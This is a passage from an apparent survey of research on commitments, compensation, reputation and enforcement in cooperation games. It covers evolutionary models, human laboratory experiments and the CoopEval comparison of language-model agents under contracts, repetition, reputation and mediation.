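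The model has four other strategies. Cooperators accept any commitment and always cooperate. Refusers reject commitments and defect. Fakers accept and then defect. Free-riders never propose a commitment, but they keep one if someone else pays for it and otherwise defect.

Han and colleagues' numerical examples use the mill and bakery's payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. The table shows what the player on the left gets when c = 0.4 and F = 2.

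| | Meets proposer | Meets cooperator | Meets refuser | Meets faker | Meets free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Refuser | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faker | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find out when proposers spread, Han and colleagues ask whether they earn more than a rival when each makes up half of the population. If so, a single proposer is more likely to take over a large population of rivals than a single rival is to take over a population of proposers. Against free-riders, a proposer gets 1 − c/2 when it meets another proposer and 1 − c when it meets a free-rider. A free-rider gets 1 from a proposer and 0 from another free-rider. Proposers therefore earn more when

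c < 2/3.

The same comparison with fakers gives

F > 1 + 3c/4.

For other payoffs, the fee must be less than two-thirds of each player's gain from mutual cooperation, and the compensation must exceed the cost of cooperating plus three-quarters of the fee.

If victims collect compensation only with probability q, then qF replaces F. The condition is then stricter than the one for a single encounter, where an expected penalty of 1 was enough. With F = 2 and c = 0.4, q has to exceed 0.65 instead of 0.5. At q = 0.55, a player who has accepted a commitment gets 1 by keeping it and 0.9 by breaking it. But a proposer who meets another proposer gets 0.8 because of the fee, so fakers can still displace proposers. A penalty that gives players reason to keep their commitments may therefore be too small to make proposing worthwhile.

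Once the compensation passes its threshold, raising it further makes little difference. Raising the fee matters more, because free-riders and then refusers take over. Even with a low fee, proposers don't always prevail. A cooperator among proposers does better than them because it never pays the fee. If cooperators become common, defectors exploit them, and proposers later displace the defectors.

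A player could also skip the agreement and punish defectors afterward at its own expense. Han and colleagues find that when either method costs about 0.05, punishment has to take about 14 from a defector to achieve as much cooperation as commitments do. But punishment also reaches free-riders, who defect whenever nobody offers them a commitment. *The efficient interaction of costly punishment and commitment* (Han and Lenaerts, 2015) tests a strategy that proposes a commitment in some encounters and relies on punishment in the rest. With a fee of 0.75, which is too high for proposers to do well on their own, a wide range of these mixtures does better than either method alone.

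### Who pays the fee, and when

Proposers can deal with free-riders by asking the other side to pay half the fee and refusing to play if it won't. In Han and colleagues' model, this raises the limit on the total fee from 2/3 to 2, and the compensation only has to exceed 1 + c/4. But at a fee of 2, each side pays 1, which is all it gains from cooperating. Near that limit, players could cooperate often and still be hardly better off.

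The timing of the fee matters too. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2017) compares proposers who pay only after the other side accepts with proposers who pay before they know the answer. When proposers pay after acceptance, they form a stable mixture with free-riders. Free-riders earn more than proposers while they are rare, but they can't take over because two free-riders who meet will both defect. With a fee of 0.25 and a gain of 1 from mutual cooperation, the mixture in the model is 86 percent proposers, and two free-riders meet in only about 2 percent of encounters. Without free-riders in the model, everyone proposes.

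If proposers have to pay in advance, the same fee leads to a mixture of proposers and free-riders, with 75 percent proposers. Proposers lose the fee each time they meet a refuser, so refusers outcompete them when there are no free-riders. Free-riders lose nothing to refusers and cooperate with proposers, so the two together can keep refusers from spreading. But a population of refusers is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies. A service that lets agents check each other's willingness before paying would avoid this problem.

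In a repeated game with an expected ten rounds, one fee covers the whole relationship, and proposers can do well without free-riders. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players who break a commitment pay a cost to apologize and continue the relationship. Apologizing helps when players sometimes defect by mistake. But if it costs less than cooperating, players who accept, defect and apologize every time take over.

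### Paying players to join or to comply

An institution that wants more cooperation can spend money on encouraging players to join commitments or to keep them. Han (2022), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, models this choice for an institution with a budget of u per player. Two players form a commitment only if both agree to join, and they split the fee. The model includes all eight combinations of joining or refusing, cooperating or defecting inside a commitment, and cooperating or defecting outside one.

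Han first considers an institution that spends its whole budget, u, on compliance. With the same payoffs as above, u has to exceed 1 whether the institution rewards players who keep the commitment or punishes those who break it. With punishment, the strategy of joining, complying and otherwise defecting does well only if the total fee is below 2. With rewards, the limit is 2(u + 1), or 6 for a budget of 2. The limit is higher with rewards because a reward for compliance also makes joining more attractive, whereas punishment doesn't affect players who refuse to join.

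This comparison makes rewards look better than they are, because it assumes that a given budget changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether it is spent on rewards or punishments. If everyone complies, the institution has to pay every reward but need not punish anyone. A reward of 2 per player is also twice what each player gains from mutual cooperation, so the institution couldn't fund it from that gain. Han acknowledges that rewards may be expensive when compliance is common, and that raising the budget is itself a social dilemma.

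Using part of the budget to pay players for joining often increases cooperation further, and the best share to spend this way rises with the fee. The improvement is larger when the rest goes to punishment, which alone gives nobody a reason to join. If the institution pays too much for joining, players join for the payment and then defect. With a budget of 1 and a fee of 0.5, it does best to pay nothing for joining.

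The benefit of rewarding participation may not extend to other games. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models two firms that do better when they adopt different technologies, one of which is more profitable. Rewards again work better than punishment. But in the version where the more profitable technology has the larger advantage, shifting the budget from rewarding compliance to rewarding participation steadily reduces coordination, almost to zero.

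### Freedom to leave after committing

The models described so far don't let players leave after committing. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025), each player can cooperate, defect or leave. If either leaves, both get an exit payoff, v, between the 0 from mutual defection and the 1 from mutual cooperation. Before choosing an action, each player accepts or refuses a commitment. If both accept, the commitment forms and each pays a fee. A strategy specifies whether to accept, which of the three actions to take if a commitment forms, and which to take if it doesn't, so there are 18 strategies.

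At first, nothing enforces the commitment. Players accept it more often than in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, unless the exit payoff is so high that the game is hardly worth playing. The increase is small in absolute terms but large relative to the low acceptance rate without an exit. Once the commitment has any cost, cooperation falls to nearly zero and most players leave. How often they leave depends mainly on the exit payoff v, which is guaranteed, whereas a player who stays to cooperate may meet a defector and get −1.

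Song and Han then add an institution that rewards players for honoring the commitment, under one of two rules. The strict rule rewards a committed player only for cooperating. The flexible rule rewards any committed player who doesn't defect, including one who leaves.

Suppose the reward is 0.5, the fee is 0.1 and the exit payoff is 0.8. Two committed players who cooperate get 1.4 each under either rule. A player who commits and then leaves gets 1.2 under the flexible rule, whatever the other player does, but only 0.7 under the strict rule. Under the flexible rule, a cautious player might well choose the certain 1.2 over a chance of 1.4, since cooperating with a defector would yield −0.6.

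With an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 is enough under the strict rule to turn a population of defectors into one of cooperators, even if the fee is high. Players who accept and defect become rare, and those who cooperate only within a commitment become common. The flexible rule also produces cooperation when the reward is large enough, but players mostly leave when the reward is small and the fee is moderate. A higher exit payoff discourages defection and leaves cooperation high under the strict rule, but draws players away from cooperation under the flexible rule.

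The strict rule generally produces more cooperation, but not always higher welfare. Song and Han measure welfare by the players' average payoff, leaving out the rewards because they cost the institution as much as the players receive. The flexible rule gives higher welfare when the exit payoff is high and the reward is at most about 0.5. Mutual cooperation still gives a higher payoff than leaving, so the flexible rule's advantage probably comes largely from players who leave when they would otherwise defect and get 0. A higher fee favors the strict rule, and a very high fee can make welfare negative under either rule even when most players cooperate.

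If every player commits and leaves under the flexible rule, take-up and compliance are both 100 percent and nobody cooperates.

Leaving is unusually harmless in this model because both players get the same exit payoff and neither can cheat before leaving. In contrast, a mill that has already ground flour to a bakery's specification would lose more than the bakery if the bakery left. Such losses could reduce or eliminate the flexible rule's welfare advantage.

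### Reputation without compensation

Commitments can also spread without compensation or rewards. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) models 100 players who watch each other and remember who keeps commitments. A commitment forms only if both players are willing, and each then pays a fee. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner a benefit, b. Observers think well of a player who cooperates within a commitment and badly of one who defects. They ignore behaviour outside commitments, so a player can turn down a partner it distrusts without harming its reputation.

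To apply this rule, observers only need to know whether the two players had made a commitment. In earlier models of reputation, observers who excuse defection against a bad partner have to agree on who is bad, and they often don't.

The nine strategies combine three rules for committing (always, never, or only with partners in good standing) with three for cooperating (always, never, or only within a commitment). The most successful strategy usually commits only with partners in good standing and cooperates only within a commitment. Starting from a population in which nobody commits or cooperates, cooperation generally exceeds 70 percent if

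b − 1 > c,

provided that observers rarely make mistakes. With b = 2, as in the mill and bakery's game, the fee has to be below 1 for each player. Han and colleagues' model has the same limit when the two sides split the fee. Reputation can thus support commitments about as expensive as those that compensation supports, at least under the model's favorable conditions.

Cooperation declines somewhat when the benefit b is very large compared with the fee. Observers sometimes mistake cooperation for defection, so players who check reputations occasionally turn down honest partners. With a fee of 1, a player forgoes a payoff of 3.5 with each such refusal when b = 5.5, and 7.5 when b = 9.5. Players who trust everyone avoid this loss and become more common, which gives fakers more victims. The most successful fakers also check reputations, because they gain only by deceiving partners who keep commitments.

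Reputation is unusually reliable in the model. Everyone observes every encounter and knows without error whether the players had made a commitment, so a breach becomes known immediately. When observers misjudge 5 percent of actions, cooperation is often much lower. Players also can't escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name, something a software agent may be able to do easily.

### From fixed strategies to language models

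Researchers can use these models to find which strategies, or mixtures of strategies, survive under given payoffs and rules. They can explain, for instance, how free-riders and proposers coexist, or why a rule that tolerates exit fills a population with players who commit and then leave. The results depend on which strategies the researchers include and how they model change. Han and colleagues assumed that the population nearly always settles on a single strategy, so their method could not detect the stable mixture that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues later found.

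These population models cannot predict how a particular language model will act, because researchers write the strategies by hand. A real agent might accept a fee of 0.1 and refuse one of 0.3, or keep a commitment until its principal tells it to maximize profit. Tewolde and colleagues instead study evolution in populations of actual language models.

Copying also only roughly describes how AI agents change. Firms may switch to agents that earn more, which resembles copying, but they also consider price, speed and security. When a developer updates an AI model, thousands of agents may change their behavior on the same day, whereas players in these population models switch one at a time.

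## Laboratory experiments with people

Economists have tested many of these predictions on people, usually students who play for cash. The students often keep promises that nothing enforces and often turn down contracts that would earn them money on average. They therefore depart from the money-maximizing thresholds in both directions.

### Enforcement that works some of the time

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, varied the enforcement probability, q. Their game resembles hiring a contractor, though the instructions used neutral labels. A client decides whether to offer a contract. If the client doesn't offer one, both get \$0.50. If the client offers a contract and the contractor performs, both get \$1.50. If the contractor breaches, a card draw determines whether the contract is enforced. If it is, the client still gets \$1.50 and the contractor gets \$1.20.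 If it isn't, the client gets \$0.20 and the contractor gets \$2.50.

A contractor thus gains \$1.00 from an unpunished breach, and enforcement takes away \$1.30. A contractor who cares only about money performs if q is at least 0.77. A client does better by offering a contract than by staying out if q exceeds 0.23, even when the contractor is certain to breach, because the client will be compensated often enough.

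Bohnet and colleagues chose values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which fall on different sides of these thresholds. At 0.9, all contractors should fulfil their contracts. At 0.5, clients should offer contracts to anyone, so dishonest contractors earn more than honest ones. At 0.1, clients should deal only with contractors they trust, so honest contractors get more business. If people gradually adopt whichever attitude earns more, honesty should spread when enforcement is weak and disappear when it is moderate. Economists call this disappearance crowding out.

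The 154 participants, students at Berkeley and Harvard, played nine rounds. In five of the six sessions, they met a new partner each round and learned only how many contracts the whole group had offered and performed. The table covers the first three rounds of those sessions, when q differed between groups.

| Enforcement probability | Clients who offered a contract | Contracts performed | Average joint payoff |
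|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 51% | \$1.94 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 32% | \$2.67 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 86% | \$2.96 |

Compliance was lowest at q = 0.5, as Bohnet and colleagues predicted. Contractors who maximized money would never have performed at 0.1 or 0.5 and would always have performed at 0.9. The actual contractors performed more often than that under weak enforcement and slightly less often under strong enforcement. Clients were too cautious. At q = 0.1, about half of them offered no contract, even though offering one was worthwhile if the contractor had just a 15 percent chance of performing.

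Pairs earned more under moderate enforcement (q = 0.5) than at q = 0.1, despite the many breaches, because nearly all clients offered contracts. A breach costs a pair only \$0.30, while failing to make a contract costs it \$2.00. Even the clients, who were the victims of the breaches, could expect \$1.02 per round at q = 0.5, compared with \$0.72 at q = 0.1.

The dip in compliance also appeared only at Harvard, where contractors performed 20 of 33 contracts at q = 0.1 and 17 of 40 at q = 0.5. At Berkeley, they performed 1 of 8 at q = 0.1 and 8 of 38 at q = 0.5.

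From the fourth round on, every group played at q = 0.1. The share of contracts performed rose from 41 percent in round four to 77 percent in round nine. Of the 69 contractors, 33 switched from breach to performance and never switched back, and only 4 switched in a way the theory did not predict. But about half the clients still offered nothing, so pairs completed only 38 percent of possible contracts in the last round. Under strong enforcement, they had completed 86 percent.

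If moderate enforcement crowds out honesty, people who have experienced it should behave worse afterward. This happened at Berkeley, where contractors in the last six rounds performed 82 percent of contracts in the group that had started at 0.1, 52 percent in the 0.9 group, and 32 percent in the 0.5 group. At Harvard, the 0.5 group did better than the 0.1 group, performing 88 percent of contracts compared with 65 percent. Bohnet and colleagues pooled the sessions and found that time spent under weak enforcement made contractors more likely to perform. But there was only one session for each starting level at each university, so a few unusual students could account for much of the difference.

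The experiment also doesn't quite match the theory, in which clients can recognize honest contractors. When clients can't, as in the experiment, the model predicts that honesty will decline under weak enforcement too, so something else must have made people more honest. Contractors may have seen how few contracts the group was making and tried to restore clients' confidence, although that motive should have faded by the final round.

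### When a penalty is introduced and then removed

Other experiments on crowding out use a game about work. A principal offers a wage, and an agent (here a person) who accepts it chooses how much effort to put in. Effort costs the agent less than it is worth to the principal, but no court can enforce it. An agent who cares only about money gives the minimum whatever the wage, so the principal should offer almost nothing.

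People usually respond to a generous wage with more effort. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Gächter (1997), in *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device*, proposed that people's tendency to return favors and punish unfairness helps enforce contracts. The benefit was large when both sides could respond to each other's behavior, but it depended on the details of the monetary incentives when only one side could.

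Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, added a limited penalty to this game and later removed it. Five hundred students at the University of St. Gallen played in phases of ten periods. Effort ran from 1 to 20, and each extra unit cost the agent 7 and gave the principal 35. In some phases, the principal could write a fine of up to 80 into the contract for effort below a stated level. In other sessions, a bonus of the same size replaced the fine. An effort of 12 cost the agent 77 and an effort of 13 cost 84, so even the largest fine could enforce no more than 12. The pair would earn the most at 20, so enforcement was only partial. The table shows average effort under accepted contracts, with an asterisk where fines or bonuses were available.

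| | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, never a fine or bonus | 4.51 | 4.24 | 4.15 |
| New partners, fine or bonus first | 6.29* | 1.84 | |
| New partners, fine or bonus in the middle | 5.26 | 7.73* | 2.97 |
| Same partner, never a fine or bonus | 12.18 | 14.63 | 16.91 |
| Same partner, fine or bonus in the middle | 12.49 | 13.70* | 12.55 |

Between strangers, incentives raised effort while they were in place, and the pair's total profit under a fine contract was about twice that under a plain wage. But effort was still well below the level of 12 that a fine could enforce, partly because more than a quarter of the contracts specified more effort than their fine or bonus justified. When the incentives did justify the specified effort, agents gave no more than that.

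After the incentives ended, effort fell below the level in groups that had never had them. Across both phases, effort averaged about 4.1 in groups that started with a fine or bonus and about 4.4 in groups that never had one, so the temporary incentives did not raise effort overall. The gap was widest among long-term partners. Pairs without incentives steadily increased their effort to nearly 17, while pairs that had incentives in the middle phase returned to their starting level. The comparison group had only 12 pairs, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

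Gächter and colleagues find that agents facing fines responded to a given wage much as before, and that most of the decline in the agents' good faith came from principals offering lower wages, not from fines making the agents selfish.

Some evidence for crowding out has replicated less well. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) let a principal force an agent to hand over a small minimum amount. Many agents gave less when the principal set this minimum than when the principal did not. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with 476 students and mostly found only small negative reactions to the minimum.

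Enforcement can also have good effects that last after it ends. Florian Engl, Arno Riedl and Roberto Weber studied groups that share the proceeds of a common fund, where an institution enforced contributions. The institution continued to affect behavior after its removal, and it made people more willing to help others and more optimistic about how others would act. This is consistent with the results on fines if the lasting effect is mainly on people's beliefs about others. Someone who has watched a whole group contribute expects more contributions, while a principal who has relied on fines has had little chance to learn that agents reciprocate a generous wage.

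*Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of this research, reports that rules that the experimenter or one participant imposes tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while rules that participants adopt by vote tend to raise cooperation.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, tested whether trust matters more when enforcement is weak. Seven principals and ten agents traded for fifteen periods in one of three settings. Agents could choose any level of effort in all three. In the setting with the weakest enforcement, principals could break their wage promises and nobody could recognize a past partner. In the middle setting, wage promises were binding. In the strongest, participants also kept the same identification numbers, so a principal could reward an agent who had worked well before.

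To vary trust, Bartling and colleagues showed some principals examples of hard-working agents from past sessions and others examples of agents who had shirked. In the weakest setting, this made no difference because principals broke their promises and agents soon stopped believing them. In the middle setting, trusting principals paid more and got more effort, but the extra effort didn't cover the extra wages, and they gradually cut back. Trust brought large gains that lasted until near the end only in the strongest setting. There, trusting principals paid well, found out which agents responded, and kept hiring them, while distrustful principals paid little from the start and so never learned which agents would respond to higher pay.

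A better contract therefore brought little benefit to principals who distrusted their agents. This is compatible with the findings of Bohnet and colleagues, who raised the chance that a party in breach would pay, which protects a client who trusts nobody. Bartling and colleagues instead made the principal's own promise binding and let principals learn about agents, which helps only a principal who is willing to try an agent out.

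Enforcement can weaken good faith, but it doesn't do so reliably. The best-supported claim is that people who get used to a penalty trust others less once it is gone. There is much weaker evidence that moderate enforcement is worse than almost none.

### Why people keep bare promises

In *Promises and Partnership*, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises that nobody could check. An investor can stay out, which gives both players \$5. If the investor enters, the partner can either take \$14 and leave the investor with nothing, or take \$10 and roll a die that gives the investor \$12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. An investor who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the partner took the \$14 or rolled the die and lost.

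Without communication, 44 percent of partners chose to roll, although it cost them \$4 and no one would ever know. When partners could first send the investor a message, 67 percent rolled, and the share of investors who entered rose from 56 to 74 percent. An investor earns \$10 on average from a partner who rolls, so entering is worthwhile if at least half of partners do. The messages raised the average payoff from entering from about \$4.40, which is below the \$5 break-even point, to about \$6.70. Standard theory predicts that the messages would have no effect.

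Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. They argue that people dislike letting others down, and that a promise works by raising the other person's expectations. As this predicts, partners were more likely to roll if they thought investors expected them to. But this could also be because people who intend to roll assume that others expect it of them.

Christoph Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they care about keeping their word or because they feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to. Pairs exchanged messages, and then Vanberg switched some of the partners. The person about to decide knew about the switch and could read the promises that the new partner had received from someone else. The new partner didn't know, and so still expected those promises to be kept. If guilt were the whole explanation,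 people would have honored someone else's promise as often as their own. Nearly three-quarters of those who had made a promise to their partner kept it, but only slightly more than half acted generously toward a partner who was relying on someone else's promise. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their own word.

Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) later found a role for both motives. In *Promises and Expectations*, they varied how much the recipient could expect from a promise without changing the promise itself. People were more likely to keep a promise when the recipient was counting on it, so expectations seem to matter once someone has given their word. The difference between the motives has practical consequences when one person inherits another's obligations. For example, a new manager may feel much less bound by a predecessor's informal promises, even if the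 customer has noticed no change.

### Paying to be bound

People can also choose whether to submit to an enforcer, and their choices show how take-up depends on who else joins. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and each token a player contributes to a common fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who holds back all 20 tokens gains 12 whatever the others do, so contributing nothing is the dominant action.

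Now suppose players can set up a body that makes its members contribute in full. If three join, each member gets 24 and the outsider gets 44. The three still gain as long as the body costs each of them less than 4, so a player who cared only about maximizing their own money would accept the arrangement, even though the outsider earns more.

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) ran experiments on choices like this one, reported in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Groups set up sanctioning bodies that raised both cooperation and welfare, though not every group succeeded. Their 2006 working paper reports that players were unwilling to set up bodies that would let some people free ride, giving up a profitable commitment because someone else would have profited more. This unwillingness to maximize money can help a group if it pushes everyone to join, but it leaves the group with no sanctioning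 body if even one player refuses.

In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that few players joined a coalition that required its members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole. Coalitions with lighter requirements didn't attract more members, although theory suggests they would. Groups did better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all. This gave members some control over what they were agreeing to, and nobody had to contribute more than they had offered.

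The survey *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* identifies the cost of an institution, the remaining incentives to free ride and a lack of chances to learn as the main reasons groups fail to adopt one. Groups that choose an institution tend to cooperate more than groups that have one imposed on them. But many participants fail to adopt an institution and then often do poorly, so the survey does not conclude that letting people choose is better.

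Groups that choose an institution may also already differ from groups that don't. *Institutions and Behavior* (Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, 2010) addressed this problem by having participants vote on whether to change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma to make cooperation easier. A computer then randomly followed or overrode the vote. The experiment could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same payoffs, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had set those payoffs. The change raised cooperation more when the group had voted for it than when the computer imposed it.

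*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) describes an experiment by Chen and Komorita (1994) in which members of a group could make pledges before deciding how much to contribute. Pledges improved cooperation by an amount that depended on how binding they were. Todd Cherry and David McEvoy (2013) studied agreements whose members post a deposit and get it back if they comply. In the four-player example, the deposit would have to be at least 12, because a member gains 12 by holding back. Ogbo and colleagues cite these experiments in support of the limits that population models place on fees and enforcement.

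### Long-term partners

People in longer relationships get something in return for good behavior, unlike those in the experiments on bare promises. The prospect of more business changes what they do even without an enforcer. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) let principals and agents trade repeatedly with no third party to enforce effort. Long-term relationships formed without prompting. Most trades began with a private offer to a particular person, and principals punished low effort by ending the relationship.

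In that market, agents outnumbered principals, so an agent who lost a partner might not have found work. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (2004), a follow-up by the same researchers, reversed the imbalance, with ten principals and seven agents. An agent who shirked could be sure of finding another principal, who wouldn't know what had happened. This raises the outside option, v.

In Brown and colleagues' experiment, agents chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Each unit was worth 10 to the principal and cost the agent between 1 and 3. Everyone knew that trade would end after fifteen periods, so by the standard argument agents should give minimum effort throughout. In five sessions, participants kept the same identification number. In another five, the numbers changed every period so that nobody could recognize a past partner. Average effort was 6.7 with fixed numbers and 4.9 with changing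 ones. Agents gave maximum effort in 31 percent of trades with fixed numbers and 7 percent with changing ones.

Principals achieved this by paying more to agents they already knew. Their offers to past partners averaged 14.6 more than their best public offers, which is roughly what an effort of 9 costs an agent. Agents who had given an effort of at least 7 usually got such an offer, and those who had given less than 6 usually didn't. MacLeod and Malcomson's theory suggests this solution.

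The final period showed which agents had been working only for the next contract, because giving more could no longer bring them any further business. Of the 35 agents, 16 gave the minimum and 11 still gave at least 8. Only 2 of the 16 had averaged less than 2 in the earlier periods, and 6 had averaged more than 7, so a principal could not always have told the two kinds of agent apart during the first fourteen periods.

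Easy exit did shorten relationships. When agents were scarce, about 25 percent of trades took place in relationships of at least six periods, compared with 45 percent when agents were plentiful. Yet the market performed equally well in both cases. People adjusted their payments to the outside option. The simple threshold in the last table of the theory section doesn't allow for this adjustment, so its prediction applies where the parties can't change the price.

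### Repetition, mistakes and leaving

Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma show how people behave near the thresholds for self-enforcing agreements. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, 2018) combines data from many of these experiments. People cooperate more when the game is more likely to continue, but they don't cooperate reliably unless cooperation is both an equilibrium and a reasonable risk for someone unsure what the other player will do.

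In the mill and bakery's game, the required probability that the other firm cooperates is (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the continuation probability. Cooperation is an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/2, but a firm that thinks cooperation and defection equally likely needs δ to be at least 2/3. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that experienced players usually cooperate little when this stricter condition fails, even if cooperation is an equilibrium. When the condition holds, cooperation becomes more common as the required probability falls.

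Players also have to cope with mistakes. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had a computer reverse some of the players' choices. In some treatments it reversed one in eight. Players saw the move that resulted from their partner's choice, but not whether the computer had reversed it. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. Many people waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and many later returned to cooperation.

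This patience prevents a single accident from ruining the relationship, but it also helps cheaters. If a player retaliates only after three defections, a defector gets three profitable rounds, the same number as with an observation lag of two. Cooperation between the mill and the bakery then requires δ³ to be at least 1/2, so it could survive at δ = 7/8, where δ³ is 0.67, but not at δ = 0.7, where δ³ is 0.34. People seem to punish more slowly when information is poor, so an experiment that measures only whether they retaliate in the next round would make them look more forgiving than they are.

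The option to leave can help cooperation. In *Multiple Prisoner's Dilemma Games with(out) an Outside Option*, Esther Hauk (2003) had participants play several finite prisoner's dilemmas at once. When they had an attractive alternative to playing, they cooperated more in the games they did play. This is compatible with the theoretical result that a better outside option makes defection more tempting, because in the theory the defector can cheat first and collect the outside option afterward. An alternative to playing also lets people avoid partners they distrust, and someone who passes up a good alternative shows some confidence that both sides will cooperate. Whether exit helps depends on whether people use it mainly to avoid being cheated or to escape after cheating.

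Hauk also found that people tried to avoid losses. They were more likely to cooperate if mutual defection gave them a negative payoff, and more likely to stick with mutual defection if it gave them a positive one. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change the equilibria, but it may change what people do.

### From students to language models

Experimenters can reuse these designs with language model agents almost unchanged. They can set q below, between and above the two thresholds, as Bohnet and colleagues did, and record how many agents make contracts as well as how many keep them. Removing a penalty halfway through tests whether good behavior depended on it. Experimenters can closely reproduce Vanberg's switch of partners by having one agent take over a conversation in which another has made a promise. Telling agents which round is the last shows which of them were cooperating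 only for future business, provided a comparison group plays the same round without knowing it is the last.

People's cooperation rates are much less useful for predicting agents' behavior. Contractors at Harvard and Berkeley behaved quite differently in the same game, and a language model differs from both groups more than they differ from each other. The students' trust changed as they watched results over an hour or two. An agent that starts each session with no record of earlier ones can't learn from past results unless its operator supplies them. The students also kept the money they earned, while an agent is usually just told to treat a number as its payoff.

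Differences in instructions also make the comparison harder. In their main tests, Tewolde and colleagues and Sajja and Zimmermann told AI agents to maximize their own payoff. The instructions that Bohnet and colleagues published did not tell students to do this, and much of the honesty in these experiments came from people who chose to earn less than they could.

Language models' training data may also include descriptions of these experiments. An agent that recognizes the game could give the textbook answer or imitate the published human results, so the payoffs and the story should be new. The samples differ too, because Bohnet and colleagues observed 69 separate contractors in their main sessions, while 69 runs of one model are repeated observations of the same system. Those runs provide little evidence about how another model would behave.

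## Tests at the two extremes: binding contracts and bare promises

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compare binding contracts between language model agents with three other ways of supporting cooperation: repeated play, reputation and mediators. They use four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game described at the start.

In their public goods game, each of three players keeps one point or contributes it to a common fund, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three. Everyone ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributed point returns only half a point to the player who gave it. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns that price minus 2. A seller who undercuts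 a price of 5 by 1 earns 6 instead of 5, and repeated undercutting leads both sellers down to 2.

The six models, from 2024 and 2025, are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. The prompts used neutral labels for the actions and left out the games' names, which makes it harder for an agent to recite a textbook answer.

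### How the agents get a contract

Under repetition, agents face the same partners again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change every round and each agent sees its new partner's recent record. In a richer version, the agent also sees the records of that partner's earlier partners. Mediators act for the agents that delegate to them, and contracts move points between the players without adding any.

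The agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. To choose a contract, each agent proposes one and then marks every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties. Each agent then accepts or rejects the winner, which takes effect only if all of them accept. Then they play the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent could propose that a lone defector pay its partner 2. Whatever the partner did, cooperating would then yield 2 and defecting would yield 1.

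Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, any outcome that gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game does. This includes full cooperation in all four dilemmas. For repetition and reputation, the result also requires that another round be likely enough.

The proof relies on one kind of threat throughout. The players follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and if anyone departs from it, they all return to the original equilibrium. With contracts, a player could depart by proposing different terms, and the others would then reject them and defect.

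For reputation, this threat requires a lot of information, because later partners can't tell defecting to punish a cheat from ordinary cheating unless they also see the cheat's record. If players see only their partner's record, the proof yields a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out. The proof also yields only a Nash equilibrium for repetition and both kinds of reputation when players see just a few past rounds, as they did in the experiments.

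### Scores under each mechanism

To combine results across games, Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The table applies the same scale to their average payoffs in each game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
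| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, richer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games.

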